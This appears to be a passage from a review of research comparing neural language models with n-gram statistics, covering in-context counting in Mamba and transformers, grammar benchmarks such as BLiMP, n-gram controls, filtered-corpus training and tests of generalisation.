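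The heads also helped on ordinary web text, in models of 340 million parameters trained on seven billion tokens. Perplexity fell from 16.55 to 15.86 for RetNet, from 15.65 to 15.24 for GLA and from 16.96 to 15.82 for the transformer. The transformer improved the most. Without the heads it had the highest perplexity of the three, although it was far better than the others at learning new languages in context. An advantage in using the prompt doesn't guarantee lower loss on ordinary text. The improvement from adding heads doesn't show that a model depended on in-context n-grams before they were added.

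### How a recurrent model counts

A recurrent model can count n-grams in its prompt too, as Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, showed for Mamba. In their task, every sequence of zeros and ones comes from a new random n-gram model. The best possible prediction is a smoothed count:

$$P(\text{next} = j) = \frac{n_j + \beta}{n + 2\beta}$$

Here n is how often the current context has occurred in the sequence so far, nⱼ is how often j followed it, and β depends on how the random models were drawn. With β = 1, if a context has occurred four times and the symbol 1 followed it three times, the estimate for 1 is 4/6.

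A single layer of Mamba learned to match this estimate closely, while a transformer needed two layers and matched it less closely. Mamba's layer includes a convolution, which is a window over the most recent tokens. When the window shows that 1 has just followed 0, the layer adds one to its running count for that pair. The state does not decay, so the counts build up, and at each step the layer reads out only the counts for the current context. Mamba failed to match the estimate without the convolution. The window has to cover the whole context and the token after it, so counting what follows each two-token context takes a window of three tokens.

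Recurrent models can't go back to the text, so they have to keep all the counts. Bondaschi and colleagues proved that any recurrent model that comes close to the best estimate needs a state whose size at least doubles with each extra token of context, however many layers it has. A transformer doesn't need the counts in advance, because it can search the earlier tokens for the current context when it comes up. Three layers are enough for this, with a width that grows only in proportion to the context length.

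This helps reconcile the result with Mamba's poor performance in Akyürek and colleagues' experiments. The languages in those experiments had up to 18 symbols instead of two, so a model must keep many more counts, and the models learned from at most 40,000 prompts. Real text has an enormous number of possible contexts, but a single document uses very few of them, so the proof doesn't show that a recurrent model must fail on real text.

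Other work favors transformers in some settings and Mamba in others. According to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before it can continue a repeated pattern, because it builds up the information gradually in its state. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) reports that a small Mamba did much better than a comparable transformer on artificial text whose character statistics depended on a hidden topic that changed from time to time. Mamba could discard statistics from the old topic once they no longer applied, while the transformer blended old and new. Bondaschi and colleagues found the same ability in a task with an explicit marker at each change, where Mamba reset its counts.

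### Repeated phrases in real text

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked for these differences in language models trained on real data. They used Olmo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Three development versions, each with a billion parameters, were trained on the same data mixture with the same training budget: a transformer, a purely recurrent network, and a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

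Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent network had about the same average loss over all tokens, because two differences between them roughly cancelled out. Where a token completed a five-token sequence that had already occurred in the same text, the recurrent network's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of the transformer and the hybrid, so it gave the right token a probability about 10–18% lower. On nouns, verbs and similar words that did not complete a repeated sequence, the recurrent network did better than the transformer, and the hybrid did better than both.

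A hybrid model and a matched transformer, each with seven billion parameters, show the same pattern. The hybrid had lower loss on most kinds of word, but its advantage nearly disappeared on long repeated sequences, where attention alone is enough. The advantage was also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones, since a transformer can look back to the bracket that needs closing.

Li and Merrill point out that a repeated sequence is only a rough sign of in-context copying. A phrase such as "at the end of the" may occur twice in a document because it is common in English, and a model could predict it from corpus statistics. But the recurrent network was trained on the same kind of text as the transformer and performed about as well on average, so its weakness on these tokens is unlikely to come from a failure to learn corpus n-grams.

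Architecture therefore seems to matter most for in-context n-gram statistics. During training, all three kinds of model seem to move through corpus n-grams in the same way, at least when they are small. Models with the same average loss can still have different strengths, however, and we don't know whether large recurrent models end up as close to corpus n-grams as transformers do, because Michaelov and colleagues trained their Mamba and RWKV models on only two billion tokens. Results from McCoy and colleagues' LSTM suggest that recurrent models may stay slightly closer to short n-grams, but modern recurrent designs differ a lot from LSTMs. If a transformer and a Mamba model of similar quality process the same long document, their predictions are most likely to differ where the text repeats.

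## What do these measures show about generalisation?

What these measures show about generalisation, which means predicting correctly on material that the training data did not contain in that form, depends on which words or sentences the researchers test. Depending on that choice, a network's predictions can closely match those of an n-gram model even though the network has learned much more than a table of word counts and can generalise well. A network can also pass a grammar test without having learned anything beyond n-grams.

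### What an agreement score leaves out

As the first section explained, any model that predicts real language well will often agree with n-gram counts. Suppose a test consists of 100 sentences with a gap for "is" or "are". In 90 of them the subject stands right before the gap, as in "The cabinet ___". In the other ten, a second noun comes between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet ___". A trigram model reads only the last two words, so it fits the verb to the nearest noun. That works in the 90 easy sentences and fails in the ten hard ones. Now give the test to two invented neural networks. Network A has learned to find the subject, while network B is an imperfect copy of the trigram model and slips on ten of the easy sentences:

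| Model | Easy sentences right | Hard sentences right | Accuracy | Agreement with the trigram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigram model | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | – |
| Network A | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 90% |
| Network B | 80 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 80% | 90% |

Both networks have the same agreement score, though only A has learned to match English verbs to their subjects. The score also depends on how many hard sentences the test contains. If half of the test sentences were hard, A's agreement score would fall to 50% without any change in A.

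Correlations between log-probabilities have the same weakness. Suppose a neural model and a trigram model give identical probabilities to 90 words out of 100, with 15 words at each of six values (one in ten, one in 100, and so on down to one in a million). The trigram model gives each of the other ten words a probability of one in 10,000, and the neural model gives each one in ten. The neural model gives these words a thousand times the probability, but the correlation between the two models is 0.86. A crude copy of the trigram model that randomly multiplied or divided each probability by nine would also have a correlation of about 0.86 with the original.

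The regression of Michaelov and colleagues left up to half of the variation unexplained late in training, and that remainder could contain noise, knowledge of grammar or both. A better fit wouldn't settle whether the models know grammar, because grammar accounts for little of the variation in probability between sentences. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* with 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. When they ignored the pairing, the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily. An ungrammatical sentence about the weather can easily be more probable than a grammatical one about medieval tax law. Researchers therefore test for knowledge of grammar with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that say nearly the same thing and differ in one grammatical detail.

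### A 5-gram model on a grammar test

In *BLiMP* (2019), Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues built 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs from templates written by linguists. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Some of the results, as percentages of pairs, were:

| Type of pair | Acceptable / unacceptable | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | Individual people |
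|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | "Many girls insulted themselves / herself" | 47.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner and noun | "that chair / that chairs" | 70.0 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject and verb | "These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla" | 60.3 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Verbs and their objects | "Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark" | 71.9 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
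| Negative polarity items | "The truck has clearly / ever tipped over" | 45.5 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Limits on questions | "Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes?" | 57.2 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 67 sets | | 61.2 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

The 5-gram model did worse overall than the LSTM, even though its counts came from 3.1 billion tokens, about 37 times as much text as the LSTM had read. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that local co-occurrence statistics alone are unlikely to solve the test. However, the 5-gram model beat Transformer-XL on verbs and their objects. It also beat both smaller networks, the LSTM and Transformer-XL, on limits on how questions can be formed, where they scored slightly below chance.

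The clearest difference came from pairs like "Ron saw that nice man" and "Ron saw that nice men". The 5-gram model did fairly well when no adjective separated the determiner from the noun, but adding one lowered its accuracy by about 35 points, compared with three to five points for the neural models. The determiner was still within the 5-gram model's context, since "that nice man" is only three words long. But a corpus contains far fewer examples of "that nice man" than of "that man", and the 5-gram model can't apply what it learned from one to the other. The neural models evidently could, which is generalisation in the sense defined above.

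The neural networks were less accurate at subject-verb agreement when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake". GPT-2's accuracy fell by 22 points and the LSTM's by 20, though both stayed above chance, while Transformer-XL's fell by only five. The 5-gram model consistently made the verb agree with the intervening noun.

Scores have risen greatly since then. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers. They found that the best transformer matched or beat the human scores in seven of the 11 BLiMP categories they compared. Typical models still handled agreement better than constructions where grammar interacts with meaning, such as negative polarity items.

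### Passing a grammar test by counting

A grammar test is weak evidence of generalisation if a model without grammar can pass it. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, demonstrated this with an experiment from Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019). The experiment borrowed priming from psychology, where people who have just heard one kind of sentence find the next one of that kind less surprising. It used seven sentence types, including relative clauses in which the main noun is the object ("The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers") and ones in which it is the subject ("The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers").

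The researchers briefly trained LSTMs further on 20 sentences of one type, then measured how much the surprisal of 50 new sentences fell. Surprisal fell more when the new sentences were of the same type, so the researchers concluded that the LSTMs represented the structure of the sentences.

Kodner and Gupta repeated the procedure with a 4-gram model, which has no representation of sentence structure. For six of the seven types, its surprisal also fell more on sentences of the same type, and the difference was statistically significant for five of those six. They then primed normally trained LSTMs with sentences whose words they had shuffled, and tested them on ordinary sentences. Again, six of the seven types gave the expected result, although the priming sentences no longer had any syntax. Word pairs could explain part of this, since "that the" often occurs in one kind of relative clause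 and never in the other. Similar vocabulary could explain more, because the templates allowed only sentences that made sense, which limited the verbs and nouns in each type.

The effects were smaller than in the original experiment, so syntax might still account for the difference. Kodner and Gupta suspect that short word sequences and similar vocabulary together would produce the full effect, but they did not test a model that combines the two. They mainly criticise the original experiment for setting no minimum size for a meaningful effect, so that by its criterion the 4-gram model also represents syntax.

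BLiMP has a related weakness. Four of its six sets on subject-verb agreement put the subject and verb side by side, so a bigram model could find the answer, and in the other two the right noun always comes first in the sentence. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) wrote a simple rule for each set that refers only to particular words, endings or positions. The rules scored 84% on BLiMP, more than GPT-2 had, and 94% on Zorro, a similar test with simpler vocabulary. In one Zorro set, choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" gives the right answer every time. A network could therefore pass these tests without knowing the grammar they are meant to measure. Such rules are easy to write for someone who has seen the templates, though, so their scores don't show that neural networks use them.

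Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also built two 5-gram models from transcripts of speech to children, one that counted words and one that counted parts of speech such as "noun" and "verb". At least one of these models beat BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same transcripts, on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets and about a third of BLiMP's. But averaged over Zorro, BabyBERTa scored 79%, compared with 63% for the word model and 58% for the part-of-speech model.

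They also counted a pair as correct if either 5-gram model got it right, which raised the score to 83%. They took this as a sign that many sets test surface patterns. But two independent guessers with accuracies of 63% and 58% would reach about 84% when counted the same way, so the separate scores are stronger evidence than the combined one. Nguyen's method has the same problem when it picks the best rule after seeing the answer.

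On another collection, of 2,391 sentence pairs from a linguistics journal and a textbook, a trigram model did about as well as the BabyBERTa models once its scores were adjusted for sentence length and word frequency. The BabyBERTa models' sentence scores also correlated very highly with the trigram model's unadjusted scores, and less well with people's judgements. Here, high agreement with n-grams does go with weak evidence that the models learned grammar. But these were small networks with little training data, and the conclusion comes from the grammar scores, not from the agreement.

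A network's errors can also follow n-gram statistics. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a transformer on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP throughout training. In 24 of the 67 sets, it preferred the unacceptable sentences early in training and still did at the end. They then checked by hand whether bigrams predicted these errors. In one set they did, because the unacceptable questions began with common pairs such as "What is" and "What could", while the acceptable ones began with "What" and a noun, which is rarer. In other sets, bigrams did not predict the model's preference. The model may have been following bigrams in the first case, but nobody tested this by altering the counts.

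### What a good n-gram control needs

An n-gram model should be built from at least as much text as the neural model was trained on, ideally the same text. Otherwise the neural model might do better only because it was trained on more text. The n-gram model also needs sensible smoothing, and the unit it counts affects its score. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a test of negative polarity items in many languages, cites earlier work in which character n-gram models did better than word n-gram models on minimal pairs. Its own n-gram baseline averaged 63.2%, but the average hides differences between languages. The baseline scored between 50% and 65% in most languages, and only 52.8% in Czech and 50.0% in Slovak, where the negation is part of the verb.

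Researchers should report the n-gram baseline for each construction. The most informative test sets are those in which n-grams favour the wrong sentence, such as BLiMP's negative polarity items, where the 5-gram model scored below 50%. A neural model that only followed n-gram counts would fail these sets too. However, a neural model could pass a test that the 5-gram model fails by using a simple rule such as "make the verb agree with the first noun", which can span more than five words but isn't the grammatical rule. The controls should therefore include such rules, and the test should include sentences in which the first noun is not the subject.

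Word n-gram counts are also a weak baseline for testing whether a network can extend a pattern to new words, because a model that counts parts of speech can do this too. After training on many determiners followed by adjectives and nouns, it predicts the same sequence even with an adjective that was not in its training data.

### Removing a construction from the training text

The controls so far leave the training data alone. A more direct way to test generalisation is to remove a construction from the training text and see whether the network still gets it right, a method called Filtered Corpus Training. Patil (2024), in *Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, describes 15 filters, which between them cover 31 of BLiMP's 67 sets. One removes sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". Each filter produces a version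 of a Wikipedia corpus, on which Patil and colleagues trained new LSTMs and transformers of roughly similar size. They compared these with models trained on the full corpus:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy after filtered training} - \text{accuracy after full training}$$

In Patil's illustration, accuracy falls from 81.3% to 74.2%, so Δ is −7.1 points. An n-gram model should do badly on such a sentence even without the filter, because "lights" usually goes with "don't". After filtering, the corpus contains no sentences of this form, so a network can't learn from them that the verb does not agree with "lights". It would have to combine what it learned about subjects and prepositional phrases from other sentences.

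Filtering lowered accuracy only slightly overall. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) reports that the LSTMs averaged 70.4% and the transformers 71.9% across all of BLiMP. On the sets whose construction the filter had removed, they averaged 66.7% and 68.8% respectively. These averages cover different sets of pairs, so the gap of three or four points is not the loss from filtering, but the models remained well above chance on constructions they had not seen. The transformers predicted ordinary text better than the LSTMs, yet the difference between them on the filtered constructions was not statistically significant. Average prediction quality was therefore a poor guide to generalisation here, and agreement scores are also averages over ordinary text.

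Some filters require less generalisation than others. For agreement between determiners and nouns, the filter removes the construction only where it contains the words that BLiMP tests, so the corpus still has "these" before many other plural nouns. The network has to extend the pattern to new words, which a model that counts words can't do but one that counts word classes could. The filters also rely partly on an automatic parser, so sentences it misparses may stay in the corpus.

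If the direct evidence is gone, what do the networks learn from? Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five transformers on the same corpus without filtering, and estimated how much each sentence had contributed to their preferences on 15 kinds of grammatical pair. Training a new model without each sentence in turn would take millions of runs, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

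$$\text{change in penalty without sentence } i \;\approx\; \frac{q^{T} H^{-1} g_i}{N}$$

The penalty is high when the model gives ungrammatical sentences higher probability than grammatical ones, and N is the number of sentences in the corpus. gᵢ measures how the model's loss on sentence i changes with each parameter, q measures the same for the penalty, and H describes the curvature of the overall training loss. The result is large when learning from sentence i also reduces the penalty.

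For each kind of pair, they discarded the sentences that contained the construction itself, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained again. Accuracy on pairs not used in the selection always fell by more than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. The loss was also specific to the construction, since removing its own indirect evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another construction's lowered it by 0.3.

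This shows that the networks' grammar depends on sentences that don't contain the tested construction. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than random ones did, but they met some of the filter's structural conditions 4.7 times as often. Dai and colleagues conclude that structure matters more than shared words. Their measure of shared vocabulary ignores word order, though, so these sentences may still help by sharing short sequences of word types with the test pairs. The largest losses also tended to be on constructions the models had already not learned well. Dai and colleagues cite other studies in which networks generalised weakly or not at all for some constructions.

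### A word order the models had never read

English speakers say "these two dogs" and not "two these dogs". Linguists say such orders reflect meaning, since "two" counts the dogs and "these" then picks out the resulting pair. People who learn an artificial language with only one modifier per noun tend to use this kind of order when they first have to combine several. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, August 2026) tests whether neural networks do the same.

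They prepared 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and looked for nouns with more than one kind of modifier, among demonstratives ("these"), numerals and adjectives. They replaced each such sentence with versions that kept only one modifier per noun, so "these two dogs" became "these dogs" and "two dogs". They then trained transformers of 52, 110 and 350 million parameters, five of each size, and measured the preference on 150 pairs of phrases:

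$$\Delta = \log P(\text{these two dogs} \mid \text{context}) - \log P(\text{two these dogs} \mid \text{context})$$

The smallest models preferred the human-like order in 76% of the pairs, the middle size in 73% and the largest in 70%. No training sentence should have contained these combinations, so the models can't have copied them. The preference was strongest for demonstratives with numerals, at 94% in the two smaller sizes, and weakest for demonstratives with adjectives. People's preference is usually strongest for demonstratives with adjectives, so the models may arrive at a similar order in a different way.

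Word association is one possible source of the networks' preferred word order. If adjectives are more strongly associated with particular nouns than numerals or demonstratives are, a learner might put them closest to the noun. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld measured this association with pointwise mutual information, as the probing experiments did. The averages supported the idea, at 3.24 for adjectives, 2.59 for numerals and 0.82 for demonstratives. For individual phrases, however, the order that association predicted matched the order the networks preferred in only 52–54% of cases, barely better than guessing, and the correlation between the two was slightly negative.

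Here, too, an average suggested an explanation that the individual cases didn't support. The control looks only at the link between each modifier and the noun, though, while an n-gram model of word classes would also use the words before the phrase and the usual position of each kind of modifier. For instance, the corpus had no demonstratives after the noun but about 66,000 numerals there, as in "step 5". Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld point out that this difference may strengthen the preference for "these two" but can't explain the whole pattern.

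### Impossible and merely improbable events

The same question arises for meaning. "Chilling a drink using snow" is unusual, "chilling a drink using fire" is impossible, and "chilling a drink using yesterday" makes no sense. Hardly any corpus will contain these phrases, so counts of the whole phrases can't separate them. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses 70 such items, each with five endings: probable, improbable, impossible, inconceivable and ungrammatical ("chilling a drink using onto"). It reports the surprisal of each ending in five neural models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama-3 with 70 billion.

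In all five, average surprisal rose at each step from probable to ungrammatical. Word frequency can't explain the order, because the inconceivable endings were more common in text than the probable ones, which should have made them less surprising. For comparison, Hu, Sosa and Ullman used an infini-gram model with counts from 2.6 trillion tokens. After they controlled for frequency, its scores separated only the inconceivable endings from the ungrammatical ones. The neural models' scores were also much better than the infini-gram scores at predicting people's ratings of how likely the events were.

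They call the infini-gram model the strongest n-gram baseline available, but its back-off rule is a disadvantage in this test. From the longest matching context, it estimates

$$P(t \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{context}\; t) + 0.1}{\text{count}(\text{context}) + 0.1 \times |V|}$$

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, 32,000 tokens here. Suppose that "chilling a drink using" occurs ten times, and neither "snow" nor "yesterday" ever follows it. Both get 0.1/3,210, or about one in 32,000. The model stops there, whereas stupid back-off would go on to compare "using snow" with "using yesterday", and might tell them apart. The 0.1 also flattens everything else, since a word that followed the phrase five times out of ten would get a probability of only 0.0016.

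The result therefore shows that the neural models do something that looking up the longest match can't do, though another kind of n-gram model might be able to.

### What a high or a low score allows one to conclude

If a network and an n-gram model choose the same word in 90% of cases, their accuracies can differ by at most ten points. In practice this limit is loose. Even when the best of several hundred n-gram rules was chosen after the fact, Nguyen's transformer made a different first choice from the rule at 22% of positions, so grammar and meaning could still affect many of its predictions.

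A network whose predictions match n-gram statistics may also be learning a rule. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) varied how strongly particular words were associated in an artificial language and tested whether networks learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. When the other nouns in the sentence differed in number from the subject, accuracy was low with weak associations and approached 100% as they got stronger, presumably because strong associations help a network work out which noun belongs to the verb. On another set of test sentences, accuracy was poor with weak or very strong associations and nearly perfect in between. Surface statistics can thus help a network learn a rule, but if they are too regular, the network may rely on them instead.

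Low agreement with n-grams has several possible causes. The network may be untrained, or it may predict badly for other reasons. If it predicts text better than the n-gram model despite low agreement, it must be using something the n-gram model lacks. That could be a rule, the topic of the document, a better way of smoothing the same counts, or a long passage the network has memorised. A network that recites a software licence word for word will disagree with a trigram model at many points without generalising. The networks that McCoy and colleagues studied did recite a training passage in this way.

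To learn whether a network generalises, researchers would have to test it on material that they know is missing from the training text, and score it separately on cases where the n-gram model is right and where it is wrong. On the invented test with "is" and "are", separate scores distinguish the two networks, because network A gets all ten hard sentences right and network B gets none.
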